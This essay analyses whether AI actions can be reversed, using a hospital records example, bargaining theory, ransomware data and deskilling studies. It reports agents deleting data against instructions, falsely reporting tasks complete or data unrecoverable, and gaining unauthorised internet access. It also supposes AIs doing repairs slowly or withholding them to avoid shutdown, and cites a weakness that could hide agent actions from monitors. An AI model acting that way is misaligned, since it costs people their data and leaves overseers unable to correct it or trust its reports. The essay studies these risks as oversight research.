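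Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether such gains are a problem if people gain as well. That is fair while the AI's policy stays the same, but if the policy changes, the person with the readable switches has no protection. The hospital would be safer if it recorded people's power with the AI separately from their power without it, because a combined score can rise even when people have lost much of the power they would have without the AI.

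### A single simulated door

The experimental evidence is slight. Heitzig and Potham trained an AI in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a simulated person from the square she wanted to reach. The AI didn't know which square that was, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This shows that the method can produce helpful behaviour without telling the AI what the person wants. It is only weak evidence about dependence on the AI, because an unlocked door stays useful even if the AI stops working. A better test would let the AI choose between unlocking the door permanently and opening it on request, and then switch the AI off. Heitzig and Potham call for tests in large, safety-critical settings with real people.

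A hospital could use the idea without waiting for an AI that maximises human power. It could list fifty tasks that its staff and patients regularly need to do, such as finding a substitute for a drug that has run out. The manager could test each task on a copy of the restructured system, with the AI on and then off, and compare the number completed in each case with the numbers from before the restructuring. If the staff could complete 45 of the tasks without the AI before the restructuring and 12 after it, she would have a strong reason to refuse it, even if the AI could undo it in a day.

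## Whether the AI will be available, willing and able when reversal is wanted

The hospital's AI can restore the old records in 1 day if it is working well. But the hospital will probably want them back because something has gone wrong, which is evidence that the AI may not be working well. Faulty AI systems cause more harm than sound ones, so they are more common among the systems people ask to repair damage than among AI systems in general.

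### How a need for reversal changes the odds

Suppose that 95% of AI systems are sound and 5% are unsound. Each year, 1% of the sound systems and 40% of the unsound ones cause a harm that someone needs to reverse. A sound system succeeds at 99% of restorations and an unsound one at 20%. With these invented numbers, 10,000 systems would divide as follows.

| | Sound | Unsound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
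| Systems | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Would succeed at a restoration | 9,405 | 100 | 9,505 |
| Cause a harm that needs reversing | 95 | 200 | 295 |
| Cause such a harm and succeed in reversing it | 94 | 40 | 134 |

A supplier that tested every system could truthfully advertise a success rate of 95%. A hospital whose AI has just caused a harm has one of the 295 systems in the third row, and its chance of a successful restoration is only about 45%:

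$$\frac{0.95\times0.01\times0.99+0.05\times0.40\times0.20}{0.95\times0.01+0.05\times0.40}\approx0.45$$

Before the harm, the odds that the AI was sound were 19 to 1. An unsound AI is 40 times as likely to cause such a harm, so afterwards the odds are 19 to 40, or about a 32% chance that the AI is sound. If the same AI then caused a second, unconnected harm, the odds would be 19 to 1,600, and the chance of a successful restoration would fall to about 21%.

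Harms that come from users' mistaken instructions weaken the effect, because they happen with sound and unsound systems alike. If such mistakes led a further 10% of sound systems and a further 10% of unsound ones to cause a harm, the chance of success would be about 84%. A hospital that knew a clerk had typed the wrong ward code could use the supplier's figure of 95% again, since the clerk's mistake is no evidence against the AI. The hospital should therefore check the database's own log for the cause before it chooses who does the repair.

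The calculation also assumes that an AI that is bad at its work is bad at undoing it, which may be wrong. An AI could plan a restructuring poorly and still use a log of its changes to reverse them correctly. If unsound systems succeeded at 90% of restorations instead of 20%, the chance of success after a harm would be about 93%.

But one mistaken belief can lead an AI to cause a harm and also keep it from undoing that harm. In *Remediation*, the software engineer Jack Vanlightly retells a user's account of Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands. The user asked it to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent believed it had succeeded and moved each file to a place that did not exist, which destroyed the files one by one. It then listed the old folder, found it empty, and reported that this stage was complete. When the user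 asked it to put everything back, it searched for the files in the folder it believed it had made.

Vanlightly concludes that current agents may not reliably repair their own damage, because the failures that cause it also impair the repair. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often the two failures occur together, and the user has since deleted his post. Another reason the effect could be stronger than in the table is that a sound AI probably notices and fixes many of its own slips before anyone complains, so the harms that reach people would come disproportionately from unsound systems.

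### Withdrawals of access in 2026

Even a sound and capable AI can't restore anything while nobody can use it. Customers lost Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, after having it for only three. They had no time to prepare because the government's order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Its ban on foreign nationals would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026), so the provider might also have been short of people to help with a restoration.

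The service that returned on 1 July also had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the requests it blocks. Restoring a database can involve a lot of coding and debugging, so a hospital might get its AI back but have a weaker model do part of the repair.

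OpenAI's own staff lost the use of its most capable models in September, when the company stopped training them and running them internally. One of its research models had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. No report suggests that customers lost access. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

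An earlier pause shows that an AI can be running but unable to make repairs. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped its research computers from running frontier models on any work that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions. An AI without tools could describe how to restore the hospital's records, but someone else would have to do it.

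Unlike in the Fable 5 case, the agents' own conduct prompted OpenAI's pauses. A developer that finds a fault in one copy of a model may stop every copy. The hospital might then lose its AI because of the same fault that damaged its records, just when it wanted them repaired.

Commercial disputes can threaten access too, though customers may get more warning. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, an AI coding tool, on 12 November. It said it couldn't be confident that Cursor's new owner, Elon Musk's SpaceX, would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for, and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

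The cut-off never happened, so Cursor's users kept the models they had. OpenAI extended access past the deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which uses Cursor's new name. Most users would have been unaffected anyway, since Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI served 5% of its customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

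Routine retirement can also make an AI permanently unavailable. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would stop accepting requests through its standard programming interface on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that versions customers have trained further on their own data will stop on the same day, and that OpenAI won't redirect requests to a newer model. The retiring version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, 16 months before the shutdown. If a hospital had used it to restructure its records and discovered a serious problem two years later, a different model would have to restore them. That model might be more capable, but it would not have devised the new arrangement, and the hospital would need to test it before relying on the figure of 1 day.

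None of these withdrawals is known to have prevented a restoration that someone needed, but they show that access can end for reasons unrelated to the user, sometimes without notice. If an AI is unavailable for 19 days at a random time of year, there is about a 5% chance that it will be unavailable on the day the hospital needs it. If the hospital could never wait, this would reduce the chance of success from 95% to about 90%, a much smaller drop than the fall to 45%. If the hospital could wait a month, the withdrawal would delay recovery without making it less likely. Withdrawals caused by faults in the AI are worse because they are more likely to come when the hospital needs a repair.

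### Truthfulness about recovery

People often hear from the AI itself whether recovery is possible, and the AI can be wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin reported on social media that an agent from Replit, which makes tools for building software, had deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change anything. In Vanlightly's account, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was permanently lost. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered his data.

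This is a second-hand account of one user's report, and better documented cases are scarce. It doesn't establish whether the agent misled Lemkin or didn't know that the rollback would work. Either way, he would have lost his data if he had believed the agent.

An AI could overstate on the hospital's form what it can undo, and so escape review. The Replit agent instead understated what could be undone. That mistake is harmful after the event because people may stop looking for a remedy, or even build a replacement over data they could still have recovered. Lemkin had a way to recover the data that the agent had missed, which weakens one argument for the actor-relative view, that an AI's failure to find a way back is strong evidence that nobody has one. The hospital should therefore get a list of recovery methods from whoever runs its database, and try them on a copy before it accepts an AI's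 claim that the records are lost.

### Willingness

An AI that is running and able to restore the records may still decline, and not necessarily out of hostility. Its provider may have forbidden it to alter medical records, or a safety filter may misclassify the repair as an attack. The AI may also object, perhaps correctly, that the old records lack an allergy a nurse entered last week. An open refusal is inconvenient, but the staff learn of it at once and can turn to someone else.

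It would be worse if the AI agreed and then did the work slowly or badly, because the hospital might lose days before anyone noticed. This is more likely if the AI made the change in pursuit of a goal that its designers didn't intend, since the same goal could give it a reason to keep the change. (An AI may also have an incentive to avoid being switched off, as in Heitzig and Potham's model of the pause button.)

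A promise made when the manager signs the form offers limited protection. The provider may update the model before the hospital asks for the restoration, and the AI may behave better in a test it recognises than in a real emergency. Evidence of willingness is therefore harder to collect than evidence of skill, and a high score on repair tasks is only weak evidence that the AI would be willing to help.

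### Performing a restoration and checking it

The hospital needn't trust the AI that performs a restoration if someone else can check the result. Checking a restored file takes seconds. Before the AI acts, the staff use a standard program to compute the file's fingerprint, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anything in the file does. They store it where the AI can't alter it. After the restoration, they compute the restored file's fingerprint and compare the two.

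A good check makes even an unreliable repairer useful. Suppose the acting AI takes 1 day to attempt the restoration on a copy, and the hospital calls in the independent AI, which takes 10 days, only if the check fails. If the acting AI's chance of success is $p$, the average time is

$$1+10(1-p)\ \text{days}$$

This is less than 10 days whenever $p$ is above 10%. At 45%, the average is about 6.5 days, and even an AI known to be unsound, for which $p$ is 20%, would be worth trying. Without a check, the hospital might put bad records back into use, so it would be wiser to go straight to the independent AI.

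The hospital's staff can fingerprint everything in the archive, but the entries made since the change have no earlier version to compare with the AI's conversion. The staff could check a sample of these by hand, for instance by counting the boxes on a shelf. If the AI had converted 2% of 3,000 new entries wrongly, a random sample of 150 would catch at least one error about 95% of the time. If it had altered a single important entry, the sample would catch it only 5% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at finding carelessness than at finding a deliberate, well-chosen change, so the staff should check every entry for the most dangerous drugs.

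A matching fingerprint also covers only the files someone thought to check. The AI might restore every record but leave behind a new password or a copy of patients' data. Logs can help people look for such extras if the logs are complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

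Nobody can fully verify that a market or an organisation has returned to its earlier state. If an AI's trades have pushed a price down, it can buy until the price recovers, but some investors will already have sold at a loss, and the rest now know that such a fall can happen. If an AI has reorganised a hospital's departments, it can restore the old organisation chart, but the ward sister who resigned over the change may not return, and no file records how well the old teams worked together. People can compare a few measurements, such as prices or waiting times, with their earlier values, but those would have changed somewhat even without the AI's action.

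For changes of this kind, an AI's claim to have restored everything is partly a judgment about what matters. The manager has no independent way to tell a complete restoration from a superficial one, so she must take the full chance that the AI is unsound into account. She should give its promise of reversibility much less weight than she would give a promise to restore a file, and agree beforehand on which measurements must return to which values.

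### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be how often a system succeeds in repairing faults it caused itself, but published tests don't yet provide it. In the experiment by Dokme and colleagues, models usually tried to correct errors that a different model had made. Ding and colleagues have proposed a test protocol that scores how agents change and recover their stored state, not just the quality of their answers. That would help, but if the testers supplied the faults, the scores would still resemble the supplier's 95% more than the hospital's 45%.

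In a better experiment, researchers would wait for an agent to cause a fault and then save the exact state of the system. Three repairers would start from that state with the same tools: the acting AI with its memory of the task, a fresh copy of the same model without that memory, and a different model of similar skill. If only the first did badly, the cause would be beliefs it formed during the task, as with the imaginary folder, and restarting the AI might be enough. If both copies did badly and the other model did well, the hospital would have good reason to pay for an independent AI. If all three did equally well, the statistical argument would be much weaker for faults of that kind.

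The researchers should sort the faults by cause, so that users' mistakes don't hide the effect of unsound systems. They should also ask each AI beforehand how likely it is to succeed, to test whether claims like the Replit agent's are usually too pessimistic. Refusals and periods without access should count as failures, because either way the person waiting for the records doesn't get them.

Twenty independent cases would be enough for such a study to distinguish a rate of 95% from one of 45%. An AI with the higher rate would almost always succeed at least 15 times, while one with the lower rate would do so less than 1% of the time. Finding the cases is harder, since serious faults in capable systems are rare and companies may not publish them. Researchers can plant faults, as Overman and Bayati did with their secret instructions to a coding agent, but an AI that follows a planted instruction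 may be easier to repair, or more willing to help, than one that went wrong in training.

Real incidents are therefore worth recording in more detail. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI has introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models. By late October, according to The Straits Times, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If each incident report included who tried to undo the damage, whether the agent responsible took part and how the result was checked, researchers could begin to estimate the rate from actual faults.

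## Whether being the only one who can undo an action weakens oversight and gives bargaining power

Even if the AI is running, honest and good at repairs, the hospital has a problem when nobody else can restore its records at a tolerable cost, because switching the AI off would also mean giving up the repair.

### The cost of switching the AI off

An overseer's main sanction is to switch an AI off or end the contract with its provider. Each action that only the AI can undo increases what the overseer would lose by using that sanction.

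In an example with invented figures, a large American hospital has an AI that will do $20 million of harm if it is faulty and left on. Switching it off and replacing its daily work costs $1 million. The hospital should therefore switch it off whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%.

Now suppose the AI has restructured ten sets of records. Restoring each set would cost the staff $6 million, while the AI could do it for free. Each restructuring has a 20% chance of needing reversal, so the expected cost of switching the AI off rises by $12 million, to $13 million. The hospital should then switch it off only if the chance of a fault is above 65%.

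That figure is too high, because a faulty AI might not manage the repairs anyway. If it could repair nothing, the hospital would lose the free repairs only when the AI was sound. With $q$ as the chance of a fault, it should then switch the AI off when

$$20q>1+12(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is above about 41%. This is still eight times the original threshold, and a provider that knows its customer will tolerate so much doubt has less reason to investigate small warning signs.

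The increase is also easy to miss. A manager who approves the seventh restructuring will think about whether it might go wrong, but probably not about the $1.2 million it adds to the expected cost of switching off the AI. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people's dependence could give an AI a reason to disable its pause button. Here the AI doesn't need to disable the button, because people have become reluctant to press it.

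The hospital can avoid some of this loss by pausing the AI instead of abandoning it. If the provider keeps the model and its logs, the hospital could later have the AI attempt the restoration on an isolated copy. This works only if the provider cooperates and the wards can wait. Asking the AI to reverse everything before switching it off is riskier, because an AI under suspicion would keep its access until it finished.

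### Dependence and hold-up

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relation between two parties and not of either party alone. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and equated it with B's dependence on A:

$$P_{AB}=D_{BA}$$

B depends more on A the more B wants something A controls, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. What B would have to give up to use the alternatives also matters. So a hospital that can't find its insulin depends heavily on the AI, while one that merely dislikes its new layout depends on it very little, even if nobody else could change the layout back.

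Power in this sense exists even if nobody uses it, and it can extend beyond the matter that created it. In one of Emerson's examples, a person who depends on someone for love and respect might let that person draw him into crime. Similarly, a provider whose AI alone could restore the records might ask for a longer contract, fewer audits or the use of patients' data. If the hospital gave up audits to get its records back, its dependence would have weakened its oversight, even though the AI was never at risk of being switched off.

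Emerson listed four changes that would make such a relation more equal. The hospital could come to care less about the old records or develop another way to restore them. The provider could come to want more from the hospital or lose its other customers, for instance if hospitals negotiated as a group. He distinguished these changes from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that the demands hurt less. If managers decide that the audits were a nuisance, they will feel better but remain just as dependent on the provider when it makes its next demand.

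Economists call a similar situation the hold-up problem. A buyer can choose among many sellers before signing a contract but depends on one of them afterwards, and that seller can then demand better terms. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, traced the danger to opportunism, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile", combined with investments that are worth much less outside the relationship. Buyers of standard goods face little danger because they can easily switch suppliers. The hospital could also switch before the restructuring, but by the time it wants its old records back, it has converted everything to a format that one AI devised.

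A complete contract would prevent hold-up by setting every price in advance. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, assumed that nobody can write one, because the decisions are too complex to describe beforehand. Whoever owns an asset then controls every use of it that the contract doesn't mention. In their example, a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run of a book. If the printer owns the press, he can refuse, so he gets more of the profit from the extra copies. The hospital may own both its old and its new records, but the provider controls the AI that can convert one into the other.

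In this model the print run still goes ahead, because both sides gain from it and can renegotiate at no cost. But a party that expects to lose part of the gain invests less in the relationship beforehand, so the hospital might spend less on training staff to use the new system well. Grossman and Hart also show that transferring ownership weakens the incentive to invest for the party that gives it up. If the hospital bought all the rights over the AI, the provider would have less reason to invest in improving it.

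### The price of a restoration

Suppose getting one set of old records back is worth $10 million to the hospital and costs the AI's controller nothing. The amount the hospital pays depends on its outside option, which is what it can get without an agreement. That option is worth $4 million if the staff can restore the records for $6 million, and $9 million if an independent AI can do it for $1 million.

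The standard method is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without one. If the hospital's outside option is $d$ and it pays $p$, both in millions of dollars, the controller gains $p$ and the hospital gains $10-p-d$. Their product is greatest when the two gains are equal, which gives

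$$p=\frac{10-d}{2}$$

The payment is $5 million if there is no fallback, $3 million if the staff are the fallback, and $0.5 million if the independent AI is. By this method, even a poor fallback lowers the payment.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a model with a different result. The two sides take turns making offers, and each refusal causes a delay. If they are equally impatient and the offers follow each other quickly, they agree at once on an equal split, so the hospital pays $5 million. If the hospital can also walk away after refusing an offer and have its staff do the work, it would get $4 million by walking away and $5 million by continuing to bargain. The provider can therefore ignore the threat, and the price stays at $5 million. With the independent AI, the hospital would get $9 million by walking away, so the provider has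 to let it keep at least that much and can charge no more than $1 million.

The two calculations differ most on the value of the staff as a fallback. If the hospital spent years keeping its staff able to do a $6 million restoration, it would save $2 million by the first calculation and nothing by the second. A slow, costly human fallback may therefore not protect the hospital in bargaining, even though the hospital could rely on it if the AI disappeared.

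It can still protect the hospital from a provider in a stronger bargaining position. A provider that names a price and refuses to negotiate can charge almost the full cost of the hospital's next best alternative.

| Hospital's alternative | Value of outside option | Payment by the Nash formula | Payment if the hospital can walk away from alternating offers | Highest take-it-or-leave-it price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
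| None | $0 | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Staff, at $6 million | $4 million | $3 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Independent AI, at $1 million | $9 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Impatience has a similar effect to a fixed price. In the model of alternating offers, the more patient side gets more, and a hospital with muddled drug records will probably be less patient than a software company. If the hospital discounted the future at three times the provider's rate and had no alternative, the provider would get three quarters of the $10 million. The option of having staff restore the records for $6 million would then lower the price from $7.5 million to $6 million. In both versions, the fallback caps the price and has no effect when the price is already below the cap.

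The right calculation for the hospital depends on what might end the talks. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, distinguish bargainers who settle because delay hurts them from those who settle because negotiations might break down. If an outside event, such as a government order to withdraw the AI, could end the talks at any moment, the hospital might be forced to use its staff. The payment is $3 million when this risk is the main reason to settle, because the value of the fallback then enters the Nash formula, and $5 million when the hospital would use its staff only by choosing to walk away.

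*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) gives some support to the second calculation. It compared the two approaches and reported that the prediction that outside options matter only if a bargainer would actually take them performed well against the conventional one. But the theory is sensitive to small changes in the rules. If a player can leave after the other side refuses his offer, rather than after he refuses theirs, several outcomes become possible, and in some of them the other side believes a threat to leave. The hospital therefore shouldn't treat the figures in the table as forecasts. The independent AI lowers the price in every column, so the case for it is stronger than the case for relying on the staff.

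### Ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell the victim the key. It is probably the clearest existing example of a change that only the party that made it can undo. The victim's outside option is to restore the files from backups.

Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, studied attacks reported to the Dutch police from 2019 to 2022, together with cases handled by a company that helps victims recover. After removing duplicates, failed attacks and reports from individuals, they had 481 successful attacks on organisations. They knew what the victim had paid, if anything, in 430 of them. In all, 121 victims paid, or 28%. The median payment was €35,000 and the average was about €431,000. The condition of the backups was known in most of these cases:

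| Victim's backups | Number of victims | Share that paid | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 27% | €51,000 |
| Present but unrecoverable | 78 | 58% | €361,000 |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 28% | €488,000 |
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 11% | €1,513,000 |

The researchers then analysed 382 attacks, looking first at whether the victim paid and then at how much. They adjusted for the victim's revenue and insurance, the year, any data theft and the source of the report. Victims with fully recoverable backups had much lower odds of paying than those with none. A summary of Meurs's later thesis, the University of Twente's *Ransomware* (2025), describes organisations with recoverable backups as 27 times less likely to pay. That number matches the adjusted odds in the earlier study, which have a margin of error from roughly 8 to 90. In the raw figures, victims with full backups paid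 a bit less than half as often as those with none.

This is fairly good evidence that people with a working alternative are less likely to give in to whoever holds the key. It doesn't prove that the backups were the cause, since organisations that keep good backups may differ in other ways. Also, only one person coded the cases, because the data was sensitive.

The evidence about poor fallbacks is mixed. Victims with partly recoverable backups paid about as often as those with none, but after the adjustments their odds of paying were less than half as high. Victims whose backups turned out to be useless paid most often, though after the adjustments the difference between them and victims with no backups was no longer statistically significant. Meurs and colleagues suggest that organisations with valuable data are more likely both to keep backups and to pay. Attackers also look for backups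 to delete. In 2019, Maastricht University paid €200,000 after attackers encrypted hundreds of its servers and its backup systems, according to *Dutch uni gets cyber ransom money back with interest* (2022). The hospital's archive would help little in bargaining if the acting AI could alter it.

The study doesn't show which of the bargaining models is correct. The researchers found no significant effect of backups on the amount paid, but this doesn't establish that an alternative has no effect on the price until it is good enough to use. Only 13 victims with full backups paid anything, and they were presumably unusual, since they paid despite being able to recover their files.

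Data theft had the opposite effect to backups. It didn't significantly change whether victims paid, but those who paid gave about 4.4 times as much, perhaps to keep the data from being published. Similarly, a provider that held copies of patients' records could keep some power over the hospital even after the hospital had learned to restore everything itself.

The comparison with ransomware fails in several ways. An attacker does the damage to sell the repair, whereas the hospital asked for the restructuring and probably benefits from it. The provider has signed a contract, can be sued and usually wants to be paid again next year. A ransomware victim also has to wonder whether the criminal will hand over a working key, which the Dutch study didn't measure. These differences suggest a provider would demand less than an attacker. However, a victim that gets its files back no longer needs the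 attacker, while the hospital may need its AI again for later restorations.

### The provider's power and the AI's

Today the AI's provider usually holds the bargaining power. It sets the price, decides which customers may use the AI and can change the AI's instructions. If an AI refuses to restore records because its provider told it to, it is exercising the provider's power. A government that can give orders to the provider may have some of that power too.

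The AI would have bargaining power of its own only if it had aims that the hospital or provider could help or hinder, and could withhold its help. Without such aims, it would have nothing to demand. An AI that wanted to keep running would still have no bargaining power if its provider could make it carry out any restoration. If it could refuse, it could offer to restore the records in exchange for being left on, or work slowly until the hospital stopped talking about a replacement.

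The AI's threats would also have to be believable. In their survey of bargaining theory, Binmore and colleagues note that a bargainer can dismiss a threat unless the side making it would have an interest in carrying it out. If the AI gains nothing by leaving the records as they are, the hospital can wait for it to give way. The AI would be harder to ignore if its training had fixed a disposition to refuse, because it might then refuse even when that left it worse off. But this disposition would strengthen its position only if the provider couldn't retrain it or load an earlier version. None of these theorists was writing about AI, so applying their work to an AI's own bargaining power is an inference.

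The provider is in a weaker position if its engineers can't undo the AI's work either. They can switch the AI off, but then they couldn't deliver the repairs that customers are waiting for. The provider would depend on the AI much as the hospital depends on the provider. The AI is most likely to gain power from being the only one able to undo its actions in this situation. The situation could also develop without the AI intending it, as one form of what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their institutions as they rely on AI for more of what they do.

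### Competition, contracts, reputation and mutual dependence

There is a good case that none of this will matter much in practice, because providers compete for customers and a hospital that foresees hold-up can demand a discount at the start. If the hospital has a 20% chance of having to pay $5 million later, its expected cost is $1 million, and competing providers might cut their initial prices by about that much. The hospital would then lose little on average, though it would still be badly off in the year it had to pay.

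It could also fix the price of a restoration in the contract, perhaps at zero. This is the simplest protection and would probably prevent most disputes. The contract may still have gaps. For example, it may not cover who converts entries made after the change, or what happens if a regulator has since altered the required format. Williamson describes how parties to long-term contracts often handle such gaps by sending disputes to an arbitrator, who can settle them without ending the relationship. But arbitration takes time, and the provider can usually wait longer than the wards can.

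Reputation gives the provider another reason to be reasonable. Suppose it has 400 hospital customers, each paying $1 million a year. If it charged one of them $5 million for a restoration and six others left for a year in response, it would lose more revenue than it gained. This restrains the provider most when the dispute is public and the other customers are free to leave. Customers whose own records are in a format that only the same AI can reverse may stay even if they are angry.

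The dependence runs both ways. The provider needs customers, and an AI needs people to supply its electricity, maintain its computers and allow it to run. Emerson wrote a second equation for this, in which B's power over A equals A's dependence on B, and he called the difference between the two sides' power a "power advantage". He also warned that equal dependence doesn't cancel power out, because each party can still exert strong control over the other. In the hospital's case, people's main way of using the AI's dependence on them is to switch it off, but while it is off nobody can undo the actions that only the AI can reverse.

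These arguments are persuasive that, in a competitive market with decent contracts, the hospital may well pay close to nothing for a restoration. They are less persuasive about oversight. If the hospital has switched the AI off and no longer trusts it to touch the records, a contract that sets the price at zero doesn't help. An initial discount doesn't help either, unless the hospital spends it on another way to restore the records.

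### Observations that would decide between the two views

Any effect on bargaining should show up when customers renew their contracts. Researchers could compare similar customers of the same provider, some with many changes that only the AI can undo and some with few. If the first group paid no more and gave up no more of its audit rights, competition and reputation would probably be keeping the provider from using its bargaining power. The comparison should include audit rights as well as fees, since a provider might prefer a quiet reduction in scrutiny to a higher price.

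The bargaining models also differ on how a competitor would affect the provider's price. Suppose an independent AI's charge for the $10 million restoration fell gradually from $10 million to nothing. Under the Nash formula, the provider's price would fall by 50 cents for every dollar of that drop. In the alternating-offers model, the provider's price would stay at $5 million until the independent AI's charge fell below that, and then match it. Data on real negotiations could show which model is more accurate, and so whether hospitals save anything by maintaining an expensive fallback.

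The effect on oversight would be easier to test by experiment. Researchers could give managers the same series of warnings about a simulated AI, telling half that staff could restore its work in four days and the other half that it would take 280 days. If the second group waited for much stronger warnings before switching the AI off, the prospect of losing the AI's repair would be affecting their judgment. If both groups acted at the same point, that prospect would matter less than the calculation suggests, either because managers put safety first or because they hadn't thought about the repair.

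Testers could check whether an AI would use this bargaining power itself by giving it a goal and making it the only party able to restore something people need. They could then see whether it sets conditions on its help, exaggerates how hard the restoration would be for others, or damages their backups.

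## Whether people's ability to undo AI actions lasts

Suppose the hospital approves the restructuring because its staff have shown, in a rehearsal without the AI, that they can restore the old records in four days. A year later they may no longer be able to, even if the archive is unchanged. They may have forgotten how the old system worked, and nobody may understand the new one because the AI maintains it. The laboratory and the billing office may also have built their own systems around the new records, and those would have to change too.

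Practice helps with forgotten skills, and good explanations help people understand a system, but both still leave work to do later. If the four-day claim had an expiry date, the hospital would know when to test it again, but people would lose the ability to undo the AI's actions just as quickly.

### Fading skills

The worry that people lose skills when machines take over their work is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants where a machine controlled the process and a human operator stood by to take over. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching the machine "may now be an inexperienced one". People also learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and they then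 need more skill than usual.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. A pharmacist who used the hospital's old records for ten years might relearn them in a few days, but one who joined after the restructuring would have to learn them from scratch.

She proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or at least practise on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene. Similarly, an AI that seldom made mistakes would give the hospital's staff few chances to correct one.

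More recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres began routinely using AI to detect adenomas, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The researchers looked at more than 1,400 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

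Doctors working unaided found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their exposure to AI and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true effect could be small or very large. In an analysis that also included patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after exposure.

This suggests but doesn't prove that AI caused the drop, because the study compared two three-month periods and anything else that changed between them could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raises this possibility in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A heavier workload, for instance, might make doctors less thorough. Romańczyk was surprised by the result and guessed that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible, according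 to Fortune (2025). If he is right, the doctors may have lost the habit of searching closely but kept the ability, and they might recover quickly without the AI, though the study can't confirm this.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran randomised experiments with software developers who were learning a new library, a collection of ready-made code. They found that using AI "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Using AI also saved no significant time on average. These skills matter for reversal because someone who has to undo an AI's change must read unfamiliar code and find faults in it. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the Polish study. But the developers were learning something new,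 so the result supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations and provides little evidence about whether experienced people forget.

Neither study measured restoration. The hospital's staff could well lose their skill at restoring the old records faster than doctors lose their skill at colonoscopies, since a doctor may do colonoscopies every week and the staff may never restore the records outside a rehearsal.

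### Understanding what the AI has built

An AI can rebuild a large system without making it unintelligible, at least if it keeps the old design. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large example. Sumner created Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, and wrote it in a language called Zig. In May 2026 he had Claude translate its 535,496 lines into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once under his supervision, and for each piece of work, some wrote the code and others looked for faults in it. Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million checks, could test the new version because they didn't depend on either language. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same by hand.

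He asked for a translation that followed the old code closely, and he thinks anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. He also read much of the two versions side by side. His claim is credible for him and his team, although he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The resemblance doesn't help a new engineer who has never seen the Zig code, and it will weaken as the team rewrites the translation in more typical Rust. It can also mislead. Most of the 19 known faults that the port introduced, which the team has since fixed, came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

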